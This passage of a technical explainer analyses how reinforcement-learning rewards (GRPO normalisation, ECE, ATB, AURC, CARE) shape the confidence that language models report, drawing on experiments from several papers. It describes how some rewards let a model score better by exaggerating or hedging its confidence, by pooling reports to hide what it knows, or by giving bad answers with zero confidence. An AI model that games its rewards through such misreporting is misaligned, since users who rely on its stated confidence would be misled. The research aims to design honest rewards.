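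In a group of two, the distortion occurs even when the reports are far apart. Dividing by the standard deviation leaves advantages of +1 and −1 however much the two rewards differ. The higher report gets +1 if the outcome is yes and −1 if it is no, which averages 2p − 1. The incentive is the same as in a two-person forecasting contest that awards a prize to the more accurate forecaster.

### When each response has its own outcome

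If a model reports confidence in its own answers, as in RLCR, a group can contain both right and wrong answers. In a large group, the standard deviation then hardly depends on whether any one answer is right. Dividing by it scales the gains and losses on that prompt by the same factor, so it doesn't change which report is best.

Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards changes how much each prompt counts. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the effect for the usual reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a is the success rate on a prompt, GRPO with large groups maximises the average of 2 arcsin √a over prompts, while Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, maximises the average of a. Under GRPO, a small improvement in the success rate has a weight of 1/√(a(1 − a)), which is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at 1%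 or 99%, so very hard and very easy prompts count more than medium ones.

These weights can distort confidence if the model can't tell easy prompts from hard ones. In the earlier example, the model has a success rate of 95% on the easy half of its questions and 45% on the hard half. If it gives them all the same confidence, it should report 70%. Under the RLCR reward with the division, the easy questions have about 2.3 times the weight of the hard ones, and the best report rises to about 80%.

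In the extreme case, the model gives the same answer every time it responds to a question, so its responses are either all right or all wrong, as in a forecast of a single event. If such answers are right on 70% of similar questions, the division again pushes the stated confidence towards 100%.

### Experiments with and without the division

Bereket and Leskovec first tested GRPO on artificial questions with known probabilities. They created 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories and gave each category a true probability drawn at random between 0 and 1. The model was a table of how often to give each report from 0.01 to 0.99 in each category, trained with the log score as the reward. GRPO drove the reports to 0.99 in categories with a true probability above one half and to 0.01 in those with one below, as the small-spread calculation predicts.

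They then trained the language model Qwen3-4B on the results of a laboratory experiment on human cells. The model had to estimate the probability that reducing the activity of one gene would strongly affect a pattern of activity in others. The test questions involved genes whose activity had not been reduced in any training example.

They compared GRPO with three methods that don't divide by the standard deviation. PPO subtracts the critic's prediction from each reward. RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) subtracts the mean reward of the other responses in the group. The third method is GRPO with only the division removed.

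| Method | Calibration error, artificial questions | Calibration error, gene experiment | Pairs ranked correctly, gene experiment | Accuracy, gene experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 69% | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 72% | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 72% | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 72% | 67% |

Removing the division was enough to fix the calibration. Accuracy, which here depends only on whether a report is above or below one half, was almost the same for all four methods, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would miss the problem. The error of 0.239 is close to the theoretical value. When true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the less likely answer has an average probability of 0.25, so reports of 0.01 and 0.99 are off by about 0.24 on average.

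GRPO and PPO usually also clip their updates, which limits how far one batch of responses can change the model. Bereket and Leskovec varied the clipping on the artificial questions and found almost no effect on calibration.

In the gene experiment, the researchers evaluated GRPO at the training step where the other three methods scored best on validation questions. GRPO's validation score had begun to fall early in training, so the table shows its reports after that decline began. Stopping earlier might have given a better GRPO model.

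### Training on forecasting questions

Proper rewards suit questions about future events, and all responses to such a question share its outcome. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The prompts included news headlines from before the forecast date, and the reward was the Brier score. They presented the questions in chronological order, and each only once, because repeating them would have let the model memorise the outcomes.

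With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the probability range, many of them exactly 0 or 1. In one response, the model called an event's probability "almost zero" and then reported 0.000. Without the division, 7.9% of the forecasts were in those two ranges. This difference fits the pattern in the artificial experiment, although the share of extreme forecasts doesn't measure calibration, since some events are nearly certain.

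Turtel and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to the loss of an asymmetry in the reward. Raising a report from 90% to 100% improves the Brier reward by 0.01 if the event happens and lowers it by 0.19 if it doesn't. If the event has a 90% chance of happening, reporting 100% therefore lowers the average reward by 0.01. In a group of these two reports, dividing by the standard deviation makes both differences the same size, and the 100% report has the higher advantage 90% of the time.

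Removing the division caused some responses to switch between English and Chinese and others to contain gibberish. Turtel and colleagues added penalties for such text and expanded the training set with 100,000 automatically generated questions. On 1,265 later Polymarket questions, the model trained with this version of GRPO without the division had a mean squared error of 0.192 and a calibration error of 0.054, compared with 0.215 and 0.089 for the untrained model. The market's prices had lower errors than both models, at 0.151 and 0.043.

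Ye and colleagues trained a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, to search a news archive and then give a probability for each possible outcome of an event. Many of their 1,028 training events had more than two possible outcomes, so they summed the squared error over all of them, which gives a total between 0 and 2. The model forecast each event on several dates and could only find articles published by each date. All forecasts for an event were scored against the same outcome, but as with Metaculus's daily scores, this doesn't change the best report on any date.

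To test the division, they trained one pair of models with the Brier reward and another with the log score. Within each pair, only the division differed. They evaluated each model on 3,188 forecasts:

| Training reward | Division | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Unusable forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | No | **0.673** | **−1.515** | 3 |
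| Log | Yes | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Log | No | **0.687** | **−1.542** | 13 |

The division worsened both scores under both rewards. Each unusable forecast counts as a squared error of 2, and these forecasts explain roughly half of the gap in Brier score between the first two models. The two models trained with the log score had similar numbers of unusable forecasts, so these can't explain the gap between them. Of those two, the model trained with the division also did worse than GLM-4.5-Air did before training, when its Brier score was 0.731.

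Ye and colleagues also compared the models on only the forecasts that were usable for both members of a pair. The division still made both scores significantly worse, but it didn't significantly change how often the outcome given the highest probability occurred. They then split the Brier score into reliability, which measures calibration, and resolution, which measures how well the forecasts distinguish likely outcomes from unlikely ones. Most of the damage was to reliability, and the models trained with the division were more confident.

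This matches the theory's prediction for yes-or-no questions, although the theory applies only approximately. Proposition 2 assumes that all responses in a group have the same evidence, but in training each response used evidence from its own search. The reported uncertainty covers only the choice of test questions, so repeated training runs might give somewhat different gaps.

The main version, trained longer without the division, lowered the Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 and raised accuracy from 41.6% to 50.5%. To find out why, Ye and colleagues collected the articles that the trained and untrained models had found and gave them to models that couldn't search. The trained model's Brier score was about 0.06 better than the untrained model's when both read the same articles. Giving the same model the articles found by the trained model instead of those found by the untrained one improved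 its score by only 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the improvement therefore came from turning evidence into better probabilities.

### Why subtracting the mean is safe

The experiments without the division still subtracted the group mean. A response's own reward is part of this mean, so the subtraction gives 1 − 1/G times the difference between that reward and the mean of the other rewards. In a group of four, the factor is 3/4.

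A response's report does not affect the Brier or log scores of the other responses. Their mean reward varies with the outcome, but its expected value is the same whatever this response reports. Subtracting that mean therefore shifts every possible report's expected advantage equally and leaves the best report unchanged. For the same reason, the ELF lottery can subtract the average score of a forecaster's rivals and still favour truthful reports.

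*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies right-or-wrong rewards when the program drops every group in which all the rewards are equal. With a success rate of 10% and eight responses per group, about 43% of groups contain no right answer. Dropping the equal-reward groups raises the average reward from 0.10 to about 0.18, so right answers get smaller advantages than they should. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't correct this. However, all the advantages in the dropped groups would have been zero, so dropping those groups mainly changes the size of the average update, not its direction.

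Dropping groups with small but real differences in reward could harm calibration more. Suppose two responses report 0.90 and 0.95. Their Brier rewards differ by 0.0075 if the outcome is yes and by 0.0925 if it is no. If the program drops groups whose rewards differ by less than 0.05, it learns from this pair only when the outcome is no, so it pushes the reports down even if they are truthful. The filter makes a question's weight depend on its outcome, as the early closing of questions does on GJ Open.

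### When the group becomes a tournament

Subtracting the mean is no longer harmless if one response can change the rewards of the others, as when a designer adds a bonus for answers that differ from the rest of the group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that GRPO then trains the model to make each response outscore the others, even without dividing by the standard deviation.

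One of their rewards trains a model to answer survey questions with the same frequencies as the people of a given country. The model gives one answer at a time, so its probabilities show only in how often it chooses each option. Suppose 70% of people choose A and 30% choose B, and the program samples two responses. The reward for each response is twice the share of people who chose its answer, minus 1 if the two answers match. The average reward is a constant minus the squared error between the model's frequencies and the survey's, so it is highest when the model chooses A 70% of the time.

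GRPO instead trains the model to always choose A. If both responses give the same answer, the penalty for agreeing lowers both rewards equally, so the rewards remain equal and both advantages are zero. If the responses differ, A earns 1.4 and B earns 0.6, so A has the positive advantage and training makes it more likely.

A response can affect the rewards of the other responses in its group as well as its own. To maximise the group's average reward, an update should give the effect on the others a weight of +1. Gao and colleagues prove that subtracting the group mean gives it a weight of −1/(G − 1) instead. A response can then gain by lowering the others' rewards. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so the responses are in a zero-sum tournament.

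Larger groups bring this weight closer to 0 but never make it positive. In the survey example, the model ends up choosing A 100% of the time with groups of four and about 97% of the time with groups of eight. Even with very large groups, it chooses A more than 90% of the time. Gao and colleagues propose Team-GRPO, which credits each response with the change it makes to the group's average reward. With this method, the model would choose A 70% of the time at any group size.

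They tested both methods by training Qwen3.5-9B on real surveys. The table shows the squared error between the model's answer frequencies and people's answers to new questions. The untrained model's error was 0.197.

| Method | Two responses | Four responses | Eight responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without the division | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| Team-GRPO | **0.081** | **0.074** | **0.077** |

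With two responses, GRPO made the model much worse than before training. On 97% of the test items, at least 90% of its answers were the same. Restoring the division didn't help. The error was 0.508 with two responses and 0.207 with four.

When responses forecast the same event and each earns its own Brier or log score, they share an outcome, but no report changes another's reward, so they aren't in a tournament of this kind. The confidence reward that Ma and colleagues use does depend on the group, because its target includes the share of correct answers among all the responses. A right answer raises that share and so changes the other responses' rewards. Subtracting the group mean is still safe there, because the reward trains only the confidence statements, which can't change the share. If the same reward also trained the answers, GRPO would count their effect on the other responses with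 the wrong sign.

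## Rewarding the calibration error of a whole batch

One direct way to reward calibration is to have a model report on a batch of questions and subtract the whole batch's calibration error from its reward. When that error is measured in the usual way, as expected calibration error (ECE), a model that hides what it knows can do much better than one that reports truthfully.

### How pooling favours uninformative reports

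To calculate ECE, a program sorts N reports into bins, such as 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. In each bin it takes the gap between the average report and the share of questions that came out yes. It then averages the gaps, giving bins with more reports more weight. This equals

ECE = (1/N) × the sum over all bins of |the sum of r − y in the bin|.

The program adds up the errors r − y within a bin before it takes the absolute value, so errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a model reports 50% on two questions. The ECE is 0 if one answer is yes and the other is no, but 0.5 if both are yes. The penalty for an error on one question therefore depends on the answer to the other. Because ECE isn't a sum of scores for separate questions, the theorem about adding up proper scores doesn't apply to it.

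Suppose a batch has ten independent questions with true probabilities of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. If the model reports these probabilities truthfully, each report falls into its own bin, so errors on different questions can't cancel. The expected gap between report and outcome is 2p(1 − p) for a question with true probability p, which averages 0.335 over the ten questions. If the model instead reports 0.5 on every question, all the reports share one bin, and the calibration error depends only on the overall share of yes answers.

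| Reports | Expected ECE | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.335 | **0.1675** |
| 0.5 on every question | **0.10** | 0.25 |
| 0.7 on every question | 0.21 | 0.29 |

ECE ranks the truthful reports last. Even a constant 70% beats them, although only half of such questions come out yes on average.

A larger batch reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With 100 questions at each of the ten probabilities, truthful reports have an expected ECE of about 0.03, while always reporting 0.5 gives about 0.01. In *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) prove more generally that, under ECE and other established calibration measures, a forecaster who replaces every report with the average of all her reports never increases her calibration error, whatever the outcomes. For ECE, this is because errors in different bins can cancel once the bins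 are merged.

### Balancing past errors when questions arrive in sequence

A forecaster who learns each outcome before her next report can also cancel errors deliberately. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with questions in blocks of three. The first question in each block is a fair coin toss, the second is certain to resolve no, and the third is certain to resolve yes.

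A truthful forecaster reports 50%, 0% and 100%. Over 100 blocks, the number of tosses that come out yes typically differs from 50 by about 4, so her ECE is about 4/300, or 0.013. A strategic forecaster also reports 50% on the toss. If it comes out yes, she reports 50% again on the question certain to be no. If it comes out no, she reports 50% on the question certain to be yes. Exactly half of her 50% reports come out yes, so her ECE is 0. But she has given a false report in every block, which doubles her average squared error from 0.083 to 0.167.

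Haghtalab and colleagues call the difference between the best achievable error and the error of truthful reports a *truthfulness gap*. They look for the gap in several measures, using total errors over T questions instead of averages. The table shows how large the gap can be:

| Measure | Strategic error | Truthful error |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | proportional to T |
| Smooth calibration error, distance from calibration | 0 | proportional to √T |
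| U-calibration | at most a constant | proportional to √T |

Smooth calibration error replaces the bins with weights that change gradually with the report. Distance from calibration measures how far the reports would have to move to become perfectly calibrated. For smooth calibration error, the gap appears in every sequence of independent questions whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, not just in contrived examples.

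Proper scores have no gap, but they don't measure calibration alone. A forecaster who reports 50% on fair coin tosses is perfectly calibrated but still has a squared error of 0.25 on each toss.

To reduce the incentive to offset one error with another, Haghtalab and colleagues include each question with probability one half, calculate the smooth calibration error of the included questions, and average this error over all possible selections. A forecaster can no longer be sure that a later report will cancel an earlier error, because a selection may include only one of the two questions. Truthful reports then have an error at most a constant multiple of the lowest achievable error. The measure is only approximately truthful, so a model that optimised it could still gain by misreporting.

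### Hedging for the benefit of the score

U-calibration, the last measure in the table, is based on the decisions people make with forecasts. It compares the payoff a user gets by trusting the forecasts with the payoff she would have got by using the best single probability, chosen afterwards, for every question. The error is the largest shortfall for any possible user. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (Qiao and Zhao, 2025) shows that this measure gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate their uncertainty.

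For example, suppose 100 independent questions each have a 25% true probability of a yes, and another 100 each have a 75% probability. By chance, 30 of the first group come out yes. A user accepts a bet whenever the forecast exceeds 27%, and each bet earns her 0.73 points on a yes and loses her 0.27 on a no. Truthful forecasts lead her to decline the bets in the first group, which would have earned her 3 points in total. A constant forecast of 50% would have led her to accept every bet, so the truthful forecaster has a shortfall of 3.

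If the forecaster reports 35% and 65% instead, this user accepts every bet and has no shortfall. No user now has a shortfall unless more than 35 questions in the first group come out yes or fewer than 65 in the second do, which has a probability of roughly 2%. But the hedged forecasts lead this user to accept 100 bets that she would have declined with truthful forecasts, and those bets lose her 2 points in total on average.

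Selecting questions at random doesn't remove this incentive. Qiao and Zhao therefore propose *step calibration*, which adds up the errors of all reports below a cutoff and takes the largest absolute total over all cutoffs. If the questions are independent and selected at random, truthful reports have a step calibration error within a constant factor of the lowest achievable.

They also prove a limit for questions whose probabilities can depend on earlier outcomes. Any measure that bounds every user's shortfall and gives low errors to 50% forecasts of coin tosses must have a large truthfulness gap on some sequences, because a user's decision can flip when a report moves slightly across her threshold. When small random noise affects the true probabilities, a forecaster can rarely exploit these flips, and step calibration with random selection becomes approximately truthful again.

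### An exactly truthful measure for a batch

In a batch, the forecaster makes all her reports before she learns any outcome. For independent questions scored this way, Hartline and colleagues construct a measure that is exactly truthful, the *averaged two-bin calibration error* (ATB):

1. Choose a boundary q between 0 and 1.
2. Put the reports below q in one bin and the rest in the other.
3. Add up the errors r − y in each bin and square each of the two sums.
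4. Add the two squares and divide by N², where N is the number of questions.
5. Average the result over all values of q between 0 and 1.

To see why this works, take any bin. Because the outcomes are independent, the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances, so the expected squared error of the bin is

(the sum of r − p)² + the sum of p(1 − p).

Truthful reports make the first term zero. The second term is unavoidable noise. Across both bins it adds up to the sum of p(1 − p) over all questions, so a forecaster can't reduce the total by changing which questions share a bin.

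A squared version of ECE divides each bin's squared sum by the number of reports in the bin, and this division creates the incentive to pool. In the example with ten questions, the expected noise is 0.1675 with ten bins and 0.01675 with one. ATB divides by N² in both cases. The same method works with more bins if they all contain the same number of reports.

The next table shows the results of ATB on the earlier example. The last column uses ten independent random draws from the same ten probabilities instead of the fixed questions.

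| Reports | Expected ATB, fixed questions | Expected ATB, random questions |
|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | **0.017** | **0.017** |
| 0.5 on every question | **0.017** | 0.025 |
| 0.7 on every question | 0.057 | 0.065 |

On the fixed batch, always reporting 0.5 scores as well as reporting the true probabilities because the differences between the two happen to cancel. When the questions are random, these differences usually don't cancel, and Hartline and colleagues prove that truthful reporting is then the only optimal rule for turning questions into reports. This case is closer to model training, where the model learns one rule for many batches.

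But the incentive to be informative is weak in large batches. For calibrated reports, the expected ATB is the expected squared error divided by the number of questions. With 1,000 random questions, it is about 0.00017 for truthful reports and 0.00025 for a constant 0.5, while a constant 0.7 gets about 0.04. Rewarding low ATB would therefore penalise miscalibration but hardly encourage the model to tell easy questions from hard ones. With the average Brier score, this second incentive doesn't weaken as the batch grows.

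Unlike a sum of proper scores, ATB reliably rewards truthful reports only when the outcomes are independent. Suppose two towns always have the same weather and each has a 70% chance of rain. Reporting 70% for both gives an expected ATB of 0.21, but reporting 60% for one and 80% for the other lowers it to 0.19. The different reports sometimes fall into separate bins, and ATB then squares the two errors separately instead of squaring their sum. The same problem would arise if a training program calculated ATB over several forecasts of one event.

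ATB is also not truthful when questions arrive in sequence. In the blocks with the coin toss, the strategic forecaster cancels every error within a bin and gets an ATB of 0. Hartline and colleagues leave open whether an exactly truthful measure for sequences can also detect miscalibration reliably.

### Rewards based on the order of answers

Some other training rewards also compare a model's confidence across questions, but they are meant to help a user decide which answers to accept. They therefore score the order of the confidences instead of their exact values.

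Suppose a program accepts only answers above a confidence cutoff. *Coverage* is the share of all answers it accepts, and *risk* is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Lowering the cutoff raises coverage and usually risk as well. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarises this trade-off. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives the formula for N answers without ties:

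AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N)/N,

where Rᵢ is the share of wrong answers among the i most confident. Lower values are better.

A wrong answer near the top counts more because it is included in almost all of these shares. With four answers, a wrong answer ranked first adds 0.52 to the AURC, and one ranked last adds 0.06. These weights depend only on rank, so the expected AURC is lowest when answers are ranked from most to least likely to be correct.

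Truthful reports put the answers in the best order, but so do any other reports that rank them the same way. If three answers have true probabilities of being correct of 90%, 70% and 40%, the model could report 30%, 20% and 10% without changing the AURC. Rewarding a low AURC for the whole batch is therefore only weakly truthful. It still encourages accuracy, because turning a wrong answer into a right one always lowers the AURC.

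Reinforcement learning also needs a reward for each response, and dividing the AURC among responses can change the incentives. If each wrong answer is penalised only for its own contribution, the model maximises its expected reward for each response by reporting the lowest possible confidence, however likely the answer is to be right. The reward doesn't account for how this moves other answers up the confidence ranking.

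*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* uses a training method called RLSR. According to *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026), RLSR rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones according to their confidence ranks. If the reward and penalty at each rank are equal and grow with the rank, the model does best by ranking an answer at the top when it has more than a 50% chance of being right, and at the bottom otherwise. The linear payoff creates the same incentive to exaggerate.

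### Comparing confidence with a cutoff from other answers

Rodriguez and Rohrbach propose a reward called CARE (Cross-question Abstention Reward Estimation), which also takes account of the distances between confidences. For a given error tolerance, the program finds the cutoff τ that accepts as many answers in the batch as possible while keeping the risk within the tolerance. An answer with confidence r then earns

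(r − τ)² if it is right and above the cutoff, or wrong and below it,

and loses the same amount otherwise.

For example, suppose a batch contains six answers:

| Confidence | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong |

If the user tolerates no errors, the program can accept only the first two answers, so the cutoff is 0.90. The wrong answer at 0.80 is below the cutoff and earns 0.01. If the user tolerates 20% errors, the program can accept five answers, and the cutoff falls to 0.60. The same wrong answer now loses 0.04. CARE averages the reward over seven tolerances between 0% and 25%.

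The formula doesn't favour truthful reports. For a fixed cutoff and a true probability p, the expected reward is (2p − 1) times an amount that rises with the report r. The best report is therefore 1 if p is above one half and 0 if it is below, whatever the cutoff. The paper doesn't claim that the reward is proper.

The full CARE reward also includes a correctness reward, a format reward and a Brier reward, which has the same total weight as the cutoff rewards. The Brier reward reduces the exaggeration but doesn't remove it. If p is 0.7 and all the cutoffs are at 0.5, the best report under the Brier and cutoff rewards combined is about 0.83. With all the cutoffs at 0.8, it is about 0.73.

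Two further terms reward variety in the reported confidences. One gives a higher reward when few other answers in the batch have a confidence within one percentage point. The other sorts the confidences into 100 bins and gives a higher reward to those in emptier bins, reaching its minimum once a bin holds 2% of the batch. Neither term depends on whether the answer is right. If most answers in a batch have a 90% chance of being right, both terms discourage the model from reporting 90% for them.

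CARE can still encourage the model to order its answers correctly by confidence. If the model must assign a fixed set of different confidences to its answers and the cutoffs don't change, the total expected reward is highest when the most reliable answers get the highest confidences. The variety terms make the model use different values, and the cutoff rewards favour putting them in that order.

### What CARE achieved

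Rodriguez and Rohrbach trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, either on mathematics or on HotpotQA, and compared CARE with RLCR, which adds a Brier reward to the correctness reward. They also adapted the RLSR reward to their setup. The table shows how many answers a program could accept with at most 5% errors:

| Training data | Method | Coverage, same field | AURC, same field | Coverage, other subjects | AURC, other subjects |
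|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | RLCR | 0.8% | 0.193 | 4.9% | 0.387 |
| Mathematics | RLSR, adapted | 0.0% | 0.217 | 0.0% | 0.510 |
| Mathematics | CARE | **42.4%** | **0.125** | **15.9%** | **0.377** |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 34.7% | 0.061 | 12.3% | 0.366 |
| HotpotQA | RLSR, adapted | 0.0% | 0.086 | 14.5% | 0.377 |
| HotpotQA | CARE | **74.7%** | **0.044** | **23.6%** | **0.332** |

Coverage at a low tolerance depends heavily on how many different confidences a model uses, because the program accepts or rejects all answers with the same confidence together. The model trained only for correctness used just four values on one mathematics dataset. Every cutoff gave an error rate of at least 33.8%, so its coverage was zero even at a tolerance of 30%. The RLCR model also kept to round values such as 0.8 and 0.9.

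Variety alone explains part of the improvement. With the Brier and variety terms but no cutoff rewards, coverage on mathematics was 16.3%, compared with 0.8% for RLCR. But the AURC was 0.193, the same as for RLCR, so the cutoff rewards produced the better overall ordering by confidence. The share of pairs in which the right answer had the higher confidence rose from 68% under RLCR to 84% under CARE.

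The Brier term, the only part of the confidence reward that encourages reporting the true probability, contributed little to this. Without it, the AURC on mathematics was slightly better, at 0.121.

The size of the comparison set also mattered. The main mathematics runs used 384 responses to 12 questions to calculate the cutoffs. Coverage at 5% errors fell to zero when the researchers used only the 32 responses to a single question, and also when they used 5,000 or 10,000 responses that included older ones. They suggest that small sets give unreliable cutoffs and that older responses no longer reflect what the model can do.

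Accuracy on mathematics was 73.1% under both RLCR and CARE. On other subjects, the mathematics-trained CARE model was right 53.6% of the time, compared with 56.6% for RLCR. Results were more mixed for a smaller model, Gemma 4 E2B. After HotpotQA training, CARE raised its coverage at 5% errors from 0% to 58.2% on HotpotQA but lowered it from 7.8% to 5.0% on other subjects.

Rodriguez and Rohrbach warn that weighting the cutoff rewards too heavily can teach the model to give terrible answers with a confidence of 0. This can happen because, with a cutoff of 0.9, a wrong answer with confidence 0 earns 0.81 from this part of the reward, while a right answer with confidence 1 earns only 0.01. The correctness reward has to outweigh this difference.

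### Replacing the outcome with a pooled accuracy

A designer can also compare confidence with an average of several outcomes, which is less noisy than a single outcome. Suppose the target is the share of right answers among 32 other responses to the same question, and the reward is minus the squared difference between the stated confidence and the target. If every response has the same probability p of being right, the expected target is p, so reporting p maximizes the expected reward. For p = 0.7, the standard deviation of the target is 0.08, compared with 0.46 for a single outcome.

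But the model may be able to tell its better responses from its worse ones. If half of its responses to a question have a 90% chance of being right and the other half have a 30% chance, the average target is 60% for all of them. The reward then favours reporting 60% every time, even if the model can tell the two halves apart. Ma and colleagues' target reduces this problem because it also includes the response's own outcome.

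Pooling answers with similar confidence instead of answers to the same question would bring back the flaw in ECE. The model could change its target by moving its reports into another bin, and it could again score well by always reporting its overall accuracy.

A method called ORCE uses success rates only to rank questions. As Rodriguez and Rohrbach describe it, ORCE trains a separate confidence model to prefer reports that raise the correlation between confidence ranks and success rates. Like AURC, this correlation doesn't depend on the exact values of the reports. When Rodriguez and Rohrbach used a similar reward to train a single model on mathematics, its accuracy was 75.0%, higher than CARE's, but its AURC was 0.236 and its coverage at 5% errors was zero. This doesn't test ORCE as designed, because ORCE keeps the confidence model separate.

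### Is a good order enough?

Rodriguez and Rohrbach argue that ranking answers by confidence matters more to users than exact probabilities. A user who can tolerate 5% errors needs a cutoff that separates reliable answers from unreliable ones, but it doesn't matter what number the cutoff is. Good calibration alone doesn't provide such a cutoff, because a model that reports the same confidence for every answer can be perfectly calibrated.

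They also argue that existing rewards push confidence towards 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, which leaves little information about how answers compare. This is true of the Brier reward for a single response, but over many responses, reporting p still earns the highest average reward. A model that reported p truthfully would also rank its answers in the best order. The Brier reward therefore doesn't favour the RLCR model's coarse values and poor ordering, which are failures of training.

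A stronger argument is that a user can often repair the probabilities afterwards. Rodriguez and Rohrbach fitted a curve with two adjustable numbers that converts each model's confidences into probabilities without changing their order. They used 1,000 training examples for mathematics and 500 for HotpotQA, and applied the same correction to RLCR and CARE:

| Training data | Method | ECE, same field | Squared error, same field | ECE, other subjects | Squared error, other subjects |
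|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | RLCR | **0.087** | 0.166 | 0.257 | 0.278 |
| Mathematics | CARE | 0.125 | **0.148** | **0.221** | **0.233** |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | **0.019** | **0.098** | 0.274 | 0.273 |
| HotpotQA | CARE | 0.080 | **0.098** | 0.274 | **0.269** |

On mathematics, CARE had a lower squared error than RLCR despite its higher calibration error, because its confidence ordered its answers better. On HotpotQA, the two effects cancelled out. No correction of this kind could have given RLCR the better order, because the curve can't change which of two answers has the higher confidence.

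The repair needs questions that have known answers and resemble the ones the user will ask. On other subjects, the corrected confidences of both models were still off by more than 20 percentage points on average. A user who moves to a new subject can't rely on the old cutoff either, because a model that has learned only to rank its answers may still give high confidence to the best answers in a poor batch. Rodriguez and Rohrbach accept that calibration is useful when people have no labelled examples for choosing a cutoff and must take the stated confidence at face value.
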